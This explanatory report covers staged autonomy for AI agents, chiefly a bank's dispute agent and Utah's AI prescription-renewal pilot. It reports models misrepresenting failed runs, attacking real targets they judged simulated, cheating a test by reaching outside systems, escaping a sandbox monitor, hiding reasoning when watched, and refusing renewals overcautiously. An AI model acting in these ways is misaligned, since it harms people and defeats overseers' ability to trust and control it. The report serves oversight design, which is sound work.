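Adding more agents as reviewers doesn't reliably help. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but the available data made it impossible to do both. The researchers measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

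Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models but only one to five points with the remaining two.

Across all the models, teams of agents scored 24 points lower than single agents, and this seems to be mainly because each agent kept to its own part. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it would miss sick patients. The gap shrank to about four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On a second task, recommending news articles, this explanation held clearly for only one model.

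Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead for the whole system helped more, and worked best when the manager also wrote the safety requirements at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

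In the experiment, the safety lead could change any file in the project. A bank that copied this would give one agent very broad access. The bank could instead let the lead read the whole case, from the disputed charge to the finished letter, and put the case on hold for a named employee. The lead could then stop a bad decision, but not issue a credit or rewrite the letter itself.

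## Why extend autonomy in stages, and what should the stages be?

Approving all 10,000 of the invented bank's monthly disputes takes 500 hours, so the bank will eventually want the dispute agent to take some actions without asking. Extending autonomy in stages means removing human review gradually, for one kind of action at a time, and restoring it if results get worse. The bank's permission table allows credits of up to $200 without approval, but the agent should need approval for these credits at first.

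### Why not test thoroughly and then switch it on?

The bank can test the agent on old disputes, but it can't learn from them how customers will reply to the agent's letters, or what dishonest merchants will try once they know that an agent reads their receipts.

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important failures occur in the process, such as a skipped approval or a privacy breach, and emerge only while the agent is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that small changes in wording can change the results of security tests, and that models may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

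If some faults will appear only in real use, the bank should start with a small rollout to limit the losses they cause. Suppose a fault makes 5% of credits wrong, and the first complaint takes two weeks to arrive. An agent that issues 133 credits a day, with a limit of $200 each, will have issued about 93 wrong ones by then, worth up to $18,600. At ten credits a day and a $50 limit, it will have issued seven, worth up to $350. But a small rollout reveals rare faults slowly. At ten credits a day, a fault that affects one credit in 2,000 would take 200 days to appear on average, so the bank has to raise the volume at some point.

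Each stage also produces evidence for the next one. Comparing the agent's proposals with employees' own decisions shows whether the proposals are good enough to use as drafts, and employees' corrections to those drafts show whether the agent is ready to act with approval.

Employees also need time to adapt, and organizations need time to adjust their controls. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the government technology agency GovTech introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only GovTech employees could use them, only on low-risk systems and without connecting to MCP servers. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a process for connecting approved servers. It also found its controls too cumbersome, so it let users run some commands in a sandbox without constant approval requests.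 By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow. The case study shows that introducing the agents in stages gave GovTech time to fix its controls, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much harm the stages prevented.

### A workable sequence

For the dispute agent's credits, the bank could use five stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Human review | Promote when | Demote when |
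|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Read open cases and record a proposed credit that employees can't see | Employees decide every case as usual | The agent's error rate is no higher than the employees' | It requests records or tools outside the task |
| Draft | Fill in a credit form, with no access to the payment system | An employee checks the form and issues the credit | Employees rarely correct the forms and catch most planted errors | Corrections rise, or employees miss too many planted errors |
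| Approval | Issue a credit once an employee approves the exact amount and account | An employee approves each credit | Refusals and errors found later stay below a set rate | A credit goes out without approval, or the agent splits a refused credit into smaller ones |
| Later review | Issue credits of up to $50, and later $200, within a daily cap | An employee checks a random sample the next day | Errors in the sample and in complaints stay below a set rate | Errors exceed that rate, or the bank can't recover a wrong credit |
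| Monitoring | Issue credits within the same limits | Software alerts an employee to unusual activity, and auditors check periodically | No further stage; a higher limit starts again at approval | Nobody can explain an alert, or the agent fails an audit |

An agent that fails in the shadow stage goes back to a test copy of the bank's systems. The number of good results needed to justify each promotion depends mainly on how much harm an error could do.

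The shadow stage gives the cleanest comparison between the agent and the employees, because employees can't see the agent's proposals and automation bias can't affect their decisions. Suppose they disagree with the agent on 40 of 1,000 cases, and a senior employee settles each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. If the agent was wrong in 15 of the 40 and the employees in 25, the agent's error rate is at least 1.5% and the employees' at least 2.5%. These are minimums because this method misses cases where both made the same mistake.

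Once employees can see the agent's drafts, their agreement with it is weaker evidence. To keep some independent evidence, the bank can hide the agent's answer in 2% of cases at every later stage that still involves employees. This would give it up to 200 comparisons a month between employees' independent answers and the agent's.

Moving from draft to approval adds risk, even though an employee checks every credit at both stages. At the approval stage, the agent's credential can reach the payment system, so a flaw in the approval software could let an unapproved credit through. The bank should test that software before it grants the credential.

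### Who decides, and how fast?

A low refusal rate doesn't justify giving an agent more autonomy unless employees also catch most planted errors. Otherwise, a careless department would promote its agent sooner than a careful one would. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping.

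The agent's owner can propose a promotion, but someone who doesn't benefit from the savings should approve it. Demotion shouldn't have to wait for a meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. At the bank, software could withdraw the agent's right to issue credits on its own and send the next credit to an employee's queue.

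Some events, such as a credit that bypasses a required approval, should trigger demotion the first time they happen. Ordinary mistakes should trigger it only when they exceed a set rate. If 0.5% of credits are wrong, the agent will make a mistake about every day and a half, so demoting it after one mistake would keep it permanently at the approval stage.

Demotion also requires employees who can take over. Approving 133 credits a day at three minutes each takes nearly seven hours. A bank that has reassigned its reviewers will be tempted to ignore its own demotion trigger, and IMDA warns that employees can lose basic skills when agents do the work. The bank could keep a few people in practice by having them handle some disputes from start to finish.

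### A stage for each action

The dispute agent could be at different stages for different actions. It might read transactions under monitoring, issue credits of up to $200 with later review, and only draft letters and larger credits. It would never close an account, so that action needs no stage.

A single stage for the whole tool would either restrict harmless actions or free dangerous ones. A thousand correct credits are weak evidence that the agent can explain a rejected dispute. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates autonomy from permission, so an agent may take part in an action without being free to complete it alone.

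Promoting actions one at a time can still leave cases with no human review. If employees stop approving credits in one month and stop checking letters in another, each change may be reasonable, but together they mean that nobody looks at a case before it closes. Before each promotion, the bank should therefore check who will still see the whole case.

### When the tool changes

A tool's record of good results applies only to a particular version in a particular setting. Mythos 5.2 did far better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox tests, but a new model can also be worse than the old one, and a bank that let it start at the old model's stage would discover this only after customers were affected.

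A new prompt, data source or connected system can matter as much as a new model. The prompt might make the agent more generous, the data source might contain text from strangers, and the connected system might give the agent another way to send data out. IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes trigger a review, and it treats minor prompt edits more lightly than a new model or more autonomy. That seems right as long as the company still runs its standard tests after a prompt edit, since a one-sentence edit can change many decisions.

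The bank can retest without stopping the service by running the new version in shadow while the old one keeps working. At 333 disputes a day, it would have more than 2,300 comparisons after a week. If the new version does as well as the old one on every type of case, it can move through the later stages faster than the original did. If the old version is unsafe or the vendor has withdrawn it, employees have to take over during the retest.

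### Published autonomy scales

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines, and to the levels now used for self-driving cars.

Autonomy scales don't all measure the same thing. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of published definitions, runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight. It mixes what a system can do with what its owner lets it do.

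Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep the two apart. They treat autonomy as a design choice, so a very capable agent can still have to consult its user before each action. Their levels describe the user's role:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
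- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise change what it does.

The word "approver" can mislead, because an agent at that level does most things on its own. It has considerably more freedom than the dispute agent has at the approval stage.

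Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body confirms the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, which the developer then has to renew. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on test tasks with no human help, then add help until it succeeds often enough. That order makes sense in a closed test, where failures are harmless, but a live bank should start with human help and then reduce it.

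Singapore's framework has four levels of human involvement, adapted from the same work, and advice on expanding in steps. A company can start with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk internal systems, and widen any of these separately.

The guidance from the six security agencies recommends increasing access and autonomy gradually, guided by continuous evaluation, but it doesn't define numbered levels. It is also the strictest of the three. It limits agents to low-risk tasks and requires a person's approval before any high-impact action, so only minor actions could ever reach the later review or monitoring stages. In separate advice on cyber defense, the directorate said autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

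| | Feng and colleagues | Singapore | CISA and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five, by the user's role | Four, by human involvement | None numbered |
| How autonomy grows | The developer chooses a level | By users, tools and systems | In phases, after evaluation |
| What prompts another look | New tools or a new environment | New models, tools, uses or rules, or worse performance | Failures and unexpected behavior |

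The two scales with levels describe what people do while the agent works. Neither has a level for a shadow trial, and both give an agent the same level whether someone samples its work the next day or nobody does. Both distinctions matter a lot to a bank. None of the three sets an error rate for promotion, so a company has to choose its own.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The best-documented staged deployment in health care is a Utah pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has written. The state and Doctronic agreed to the pilot on January 6, 2026 (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It covers about 190 common drugs and runs for 12 months.

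In the first phase of Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal, physicians review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review decisions afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. These phases correspond closely to the stages of approval and later review. Companies in the program must also report safety data and face "clear termination triggers if problems emerge" (HIT Consultant, 2026), which amount to a demotion rule.

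In May, Doctronic published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

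For 100 typical requests, this means the AI would recommend 72 renewals. The first physician would accept about 66 of them, and about two would satisfy neither physician. The AI would pass the other 28 requests to a physician, though it could have approved about nine of them.

The 97% figure is based on a lenient standard, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician accepts it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has started an independent review. The figures are still useful because they separate unsafe renewals, which could injure a patient, from unnecessary referrals, which mostly waste time.

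Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The 91% agreement rate applies only to the system before any such change, so a tuned version should go back to full physician review, at least for the kinds of requests it used to refer to a physician.

A new task needs its own trial. In an earlier study by the company, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99% of urgent-care telehealth cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). That result helped persuade Utah to approve the pilot, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a diabetic patient should stay on the same drug. The 99% and 91% figures therefore can't be compared directly or substituted for each other.

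Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it offers evidence on how to start a staged deployment but not yet on how to expand one. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the next phase, while Stanford Health Policy describes a review of all 1,000 patients. If each patient makes one request, the first account implies 100 reviews and the second implies 1,000.

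Some companies stop partway. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. According to IMDA's case study, the agents make no decisions, and employees validate and approve the memos. Because a flawed memo could lead the bank to accept laundered money, it may be right to keep the agents at the draft stage permanently.

### The cost of waiting

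Extending autonomy slowly can hurt patients. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from trouble getting prescriptions. Pavelle has a product to sell, and renewals are only part of that trouble. Still, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor to renew the prescription is worse off.

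However, much of this benefit arrives before full autonomy. Utah's patients can already request renewals online while physicians review them. The early stages do delay the saving in physicians' time, and that delay may limit how many patients the service can take.

Fraud detection is a harder case, because stolen money can leave an account in the minutes it takes someone to approve a block. The bank could let an agent take a more reversible action without approval, such as placing a one-hour hold on a suspicious payment while an employee decides whether to cancel it. Suppose faster holds would save $10,000 a day and wrongful holds would cost customers $2,000 a day. Each extra month of the trial then costs about $240,000, so the bank should shorten it unless there's a serious chance that the agent is much worse than it looks.

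The security agencies would be more cautious. Their guidance, as Cybersecurity Dive quotes it, puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until evaluation methods mature. That is sensible for a power grid but may be too cautious for a one-hour hold, which is already reversible and contained.

### Easy cases and hard ones

A good average can hide poor results on difficult work. Suppose 95% of disputes are simple, such as duplicate charges, and the agent gets 0.2% of them wrong. The other 5% involve conflicting evidence, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.69%, which looks fine if the bank's limit is 1%.

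The bank can avoid this by counting the agent's results separately for each type of case and giving it more autonomy only on the types it handles well. Doctronic similarly left injectable drugs out of its first list. Where possible, ordinary rules rather than the agent should sort the cases, using facts such as the amount and the number of documents, because an agent that misunderstands a hard case may also label it as easy.

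This doesn't solve the problem of cases that are both rare and serious. If a kind of dispute comes up only five times a year, the bank will never collect enough results to promote the agent on it. Those cases should stay with an employee indefinitely, which takes little staff time because there are so few of them.

### Commercial pressure

A company that has announced an autonomous product has a strong reason to find that the product passed each stage. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The program's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it began and asked the state to suspend it.

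The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that each such agreement is a "controlled test". Physician review of every refill is a good answer for the first phase, but it no longer applies once physicians stop reviewing them in advance. The state has since set up a joint working group with the licensing board, which would have been more useful before the launch.

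Stages are less likely to become a formality if a company writes down the promotion and demotion rules before seeing any results, has someone outside the product team check the data, and treats remaining at a stage as an acceptable outcome. Promising full autonomy by a certain date undermines all of this. Even good rules have limited effect, because the company that wrote them can rewrite them. Doing so is more awkward when an outside reviewer or a regulator can see the original version.

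### Tasks that need little or no trial

Some tasks don't need all five stages. Suppose the bank wants a tool to label incoming disputes as duplicate charges, missing goods or suspected fraud. If any employee can correct a wrong label in a minute, the bank could run the tool in shadow for a few days and then go straight to later review. Feng and colleagues make the related point that even a less capable agent can work autonomously on a simple, well-defined task.

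The drug maker MSD already adjusts its process in this way, according to IMDA. It sorts agents into five levels of agency and approves the lowest through a lightweight process. The highest levels need extra technical controls, and MSD won't allow them until it has built software that enforces its rules while agents run.

The bank should still check whether the task is as harmless as it looks. If fraud cases go to a faster queue, a wrong label could leave a customer's stolen card active for another day. The bank could keep the short trial for the other labels and have ordinary code send every dispute that mentions a stolen card to an employee.

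## What evidence is enough to let a tool act without review?

The evidence has to show that errors are rare enough, given how much harm one error can do. If an agent issues credits of up to $200 for a bank, a few thousand checked cases may be enough, provided the bank can also notice a problem quickly, stop the agent and reverse the credits. An action that could injure a patient needs far more cases than most hospitals could check, so a clinician should usually continue to review each such action before the tool takes it.

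### How many clean cases?

Suppose employees check 300 of the dispute agent's decisions and find no material error, meaning one the bank would have to put right, such as rejecting a valid dispute. The agent's error rate could still be well above zero. If it gets a share *p* of cases wrong and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases in a row are all correct is

*(1 − p)^n*

An agent with a 1% error rate would complete 300 cases without a mistake about 5% of the time, and an agent with a 2% error rate would do so about once in 430 attempts. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate after 300 error-free cases. For any large number *n* of error-free cases, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

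An error rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong decisions in the bank's 10,000 disputes a month. If all of them were wrong credits at the $200 limit, they would cost $20,000. More clean cases lower the bound in proportion:

| Clean cases | Highest likely error rate | Wrong decisions a month | Most they could cost | Time to check the cases, at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $20,000 | 15 hours |
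| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $2,000 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $200 | 1,500 hours |

The agent's error rate may be far below the bound, but the bank can't know that until it has checked more cases. Very low error rates take a long time to demonstrate. The bank receives 30,000 disputes every three months, and if employees check only 5% of them, they will need five years to check 30,000.

The number of cases the bank needs also depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent handles *V* cases a month, can lose at most *H* on each, and the bank will accept a monthly loss of *L*, the bank needs about

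*n = 3 × V × H / L*

clean cases. With a $200 limit and an acceptable loss of $2,000, that is 3,000 cases. With a $50 limit it is 750, so the bank can let the agent issue $50 credits much sooner.

The trial can continue after an error. The bound is about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two, so with one error in 3,000 cases, the error rate could be as high as about 0.16%, or 16 wrong decisions a month. The bank shouldn't restart the count after each error and report only the final clean run, because an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run of 300 in ten separate attempts. If the developers fix a fault, they can fairly start a new count, but they should use new cases because the agent will probably pass the ones they used to make the fix.

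Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 80%, the bound rises to 3.75/*n*, or 1.25% when they find no errors in 300 cases. At the 60% detection rate in the earlier example of planted letters, it is 5/*n*. If the bank's reviewers did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the bound would be about 22/*n*, or more than 7% for the same 300 cases.

A bank might reasonably object to a 0.1% error limit because its employees make mistakes too. In the earlier shadow trial, the agent was wrong in at least 15 of 1,000 cases and the employees in at least 25. Fifteen errors in 1,000 cases give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the agent's error rate, slightly below the employees' measured rate. The bank could sensibly accept that for small credits, since insisting on 0.1% would leave the work with employees, who made more mistakes in the trial. But there is a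 case for asking more of the agent, because its errors are more likely to have a common cause, and one fault can affect hundreds of customers before anyone notices.

### When the calculation fails

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future cases will resemble the ones employees checked and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Disputes don't fully meet either condition.

Customers dispute different things in December than in March, and merchants introduce new subscription terms, so a sample from one quiet month is weak evidence about the rest of the year. A new model version can also immediately make the old sample irrelevant.

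Errors also come in groups. If a payment company changes the layout of its receipts, the agent may misread every one of them. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures how alike those cases are, from 0 to 1. If the bank's 3,000 clean cases came in groups of 100 from the same merchants, and *ρ* was 0.1, they would count as only about 275 independent cases. The bound would be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Unfortunately, a clean run contains no errors from which to estimate *ρ*. The bank can largely avoid the problem by checking a few cases from each of many merchants.

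A random sample contains few examples of uncommon disputes. If one type makes up 5% of disputes, a sample of 300 will include about 15, and even if the tool gets all 15 right, its error rate on that type could still be as high as 18%. The bank can add past disputes of that type, or write invented ones, until it has enough. Invented cases may be easier than real ones, so they deserve less weight.

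An error rate measured on randomly chosen cases doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker chooses the input. The bank should hire testers, show them the agent's instructions and rules, and ask them to cause the largest loss they can. The largest loss they achieve is the most useful result. If they obtain a $200 credit with a fake receipt, the bank should assume that an attacker could do the same 125 times a day before the $25,000 cap stops the agent. If they obtain nothing in two weeks, other attackers, or the same testers with more time, could still succeed.

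The bank therefore needs a limit on total loss that doesn't depend on the error rate. The daily cap limits the loss on any one day, and next-day checks limit how many days a fault is likely to continue. Checking 5% of 133 daily credits means reviewing about seven a day. If a fault makes half of all credits wrong, the sample will miss it less than 1% of the time. If it makes 5% wrong, the sample will include an error on only about 30% of days, but the fault will cost at most about $1,300 a day. The bank could also return the agent to the approval stage once confirmed losses pass, say, $5,000 in a month.

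All of this fails if the reviewers can't recognize the agent's errors. If the agent accepts a misleading receipt, the reviewers may accept it too, so some checks should use evidence from another source, such as a call to the merchant.

### How well do tests predict real use?

A model's benchmark scores are a poor substitute for results on the bank's own cases. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six recent models attempted tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company looking only at the index might have expected those two to do the work unaided.

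An earlier round in October used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A dispute agent could make a similar mistake if its search of a merchant's records timed out and it reported that the merchant had no record of the sale.

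Epoch's tasks were few, and most were harder to define than a card dispute. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Usually getting an acceptable result is enough for a chart that an employee will look at, but not for a payment made without review.

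A model may also suspect that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to ifeng, a Chinese news site. Anthropic's audit used a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. By that measure, the rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that information, nobody can correct test results for the effect of awareness.

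Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in an AISI hacking exercise, including trying to tamper with software used by real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Because a model can mistake real people for part of an exercise, a bad test result deserves attention even if the model seemed to think nothing was real.

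A model may also cheat. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. In a shadow trial, an agent could cheat more simply. If the case notes contain the employee's decision, the agent might copy it and appear almost perfect. The bank's software should hide those notes until the agent has answered.

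The shadow stage has a big advantage because the agent works on real disputes as they arrive and has few clues that this is a trial. The bank should also give the agent the same tools it will have when live, since an agent without the credit tool could work out that no credits will be paid. Software can accept and record each proposed credit without paying it. Once the agent is live, the bank should choose cases to check at random, without signaling to the agent which ones it will check.

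### Evidence that the bank is in control

A low error rate shows that the agent has handled disputes well so far, but not that anyone would notice if it stopped doing so. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A bank needs evidence that it can do all three.

*Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, and a Cambridge research initiative, suggests looking at the deployed system, including what it can access and what authority it holds, rather than at the model alone. One of its tests is whether a firm controls the outcomes it intends as well as the actions it permits. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't create supervisory requirements.

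If every credit in the dispute agent's log was under $200 and went to the account in the case, the log shows that the agent stayed within its permissions. Those credits could still have gone to customers whose charges were genuine. To show control over outcomes, the bank would have to compare a sample of credits with what happened between the customer and the merchant.

Someone outside the product team should make that comparison and decide what counts as an error. If the team counts only the mistakes that customers complain about, the agent could give away thousands of dollars and keep a perfect record, because customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed. The outside validator should also draw a new sample rather than reuse the team's. If the team reported 3,000 clean cases and the validator finds four errors in 100 of them, the bank should discard the team's figure.

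The bank can check its logs against its accounts. If the agent's log shows 4,000 credits in a month and the payment system shows 4,012, then 12 credits bypassed the enforcement point or the log lost them. Either is a good reason to return the agent to the approval stage until someone finds the cause.

Live monitoring can be fairly simple. The agent issues about 133 credits on an average day, and with only random variation, about 95% of days would fall between 110 and 156. An alert at 170 credits would rarely go off by chance, though the bank would have to allow for busy Mondays. At $120 each, 170 credits come to about $20,400, so the alert would reach an employee before the agent reached its cap. Similar alerts for each merchant would catch a smaller fraud that wouldn't stand out in the daily total.

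Many companies also use a second model as a monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) treats this with some caution because many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The institute's own tests suggest that monitoring is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

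In one experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox with weak protection. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, ifeng reports. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

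An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. But a bank shouldn't let an agent act without review just because a second model is reading its reasoning. Totals from the payment system are better evidence because the agent can't change them.

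### Stopping the agent and carrying on without it

An untested stop button is weak evidence that the bank can stop the agent. The bank should run a drill, ideally on an ordinary workday with little warning, and measure how long the agent keeps working after someone presses the button. The agent can use its current token for up to five minutes if the button only prevents the authorization server from issuing new ones, but it stops at its next call if the enforcement point refuses every call.

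A drill will also reveal unfinished work. The agent might have issued a credit but not drafted the letter, or closed a case without recording why. Employees need a list of these cases and the steps the agent completed in each, or they may pay the same customer twice. Part of DFSA's paper covers finishing such work and reconciling the results.

Undoing the agent's work is slower than stopping it. If reversing one credit takes five minutes, reversing a day's credits takes about 11 hours. Some customers will have spent the money, and the bank may decide that recovering $80 isn't worth a dispute. The bank should test the reversal process on real mistakes during the approval stage, while there are few of them. The agent shouldn't have permission to reverse credits in bulk, since a hijacked agent could use it to take money from customers.

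Recovery requires correct records as well as restored service. DFSA uses the term "trusted recovery" for restoring critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. If a faulty agent wrongly wrote "customer has a history of false claims" in 200 files, switching it off and reversing its credits would leave those notes in place. Employees might then reject valid disputes because of them for years. The bank therefore needs to be able to find everything the agent wrote as well as every credit it issued.

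Finally, someone has to do the work while the agent is off. If an employee needs 15 minutes to handle a dispute from start to finish, 333 disputes a day require 83 hours of work, or about 11 full-time employees. A bank that has kept only two people practiced at handling disputes could handle about 60 a day, and its backlog would grow by more than 270 a day. It might be able to borrow staff from another department, let ordinary code refund the smallest charges, or go back to an earlier version of the agent that only drafts. The bank should try its plan for a full day before relying on it.

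An agent from a second vendor can also serve as a fallback, but it may run on the same model or cloud service as the first. DFSA warns that using varied direct suppliers can hide dependence on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. The bank has to ask each vendor what its product runs on.

### Vendor changes and liability

The bank's evidence applies to one version of the agent, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes to the model, safety filters and connected tools. The notice period should be longer than a retest takes. Running 3,000 disputes in shadow mode takes nine days, and employees then need time to check the results, so 30 days' notice would be reasonable. For a task that needs 30,000 cases, collecting them alone would take 90 days.

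Vendors can also change a product without realizing that the change matters. The bank could run the same 200 old disputes through the agent every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. A model's answers can vary a little between runs, so two or three differences might be normal. If 15 answers change on the same night, someone should call the vendor and require approval for the agent's actions again until there's an explanation.

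The contract should also settle who pays for errors. Suppose a bad update makes the agent wrongly reject 500 disputes, and some customers miss rent payments as a result. The customers didn't choose the agent, so the bank should compensate them and can then try to recover the cost from the vendor. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $100,000, the bank bears any cost above that. The bank should include this possible loss when it decides whether the agent is worth using.

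Agreeing in advance who is liable for a tool's errors gives that party a financial reason to prevent them. A vendor that pays nothing for a bad update has less reason to test it. Payment can't repair the harm from some actions, such as a wrong change to a patient's treatment, so a generous contract doesn't justify letting a tool take them without approval.

### Three decisions

Financial regulators are moving toward deciding separately for each kind of action whether an agent needs approval. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports a recommendation that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. In Britain, the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond providing information to move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale, according to Albu.

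Drafting a letter needs the least evidence, provided that an employee sends it. The agent can write drafts without asking anyone, and a few hundred will show whether they save time. The bank should spend most of its effort checking that employees catch planted errors. Letting the agent send letters by itself is a different action that needs a new decision, because nobody can recall a sent letter.

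Before letting an agent issue small credits without review, the bank needs evidence of its error rate, which it can collect within weeks. It also needs the caps, the independent check and a successful stop drill. If one of these is missing, extra clean cases don't make up for it. An agent with 30,000 clean cases and no working stop button could still pay out $25,000 a day after a bad update.

Letting a tool change medication orders without review is much harder to justify. If a hospital makes 10,000 such changes a month, even 30,000 clean cases could still be consistent with one serious error a month, and harm to one patient a month is much more serious than $200. It is also harder to tell whether a case is clean. A patient who gets worse two weeks after a change may be reacting to the drug or may just be ill, so reviewers will miss some errors and attribute to the agent some harm it didn't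 cause. Results from a program such as Utah's, where the AI renews an existing prescription, don't transfer to a tool that changes the drug or the dose.

A hospital could still let the agent take narrower actions without approval. For example, software might allow it to replace a brand-name drug with an identical generic at the same dose, and block every other change. A large trial might also find that the agent causes fewer serious errors alone than when clinicians approve its changes, since clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice or reject good advice. Until a hospital has such evidence, it should keep the approval step and give clinicians enough time to review the changes.

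| | Draft a letter | Issue a credit of up to $200 | Change a medication order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of one error | A misleading letter, if the employee misses the error | A $200 loss | Serious injury or death |
| Can the organization undo it? | Yes, until an employee sends it | Usually, but slowly | Only before the patient takes the drug |
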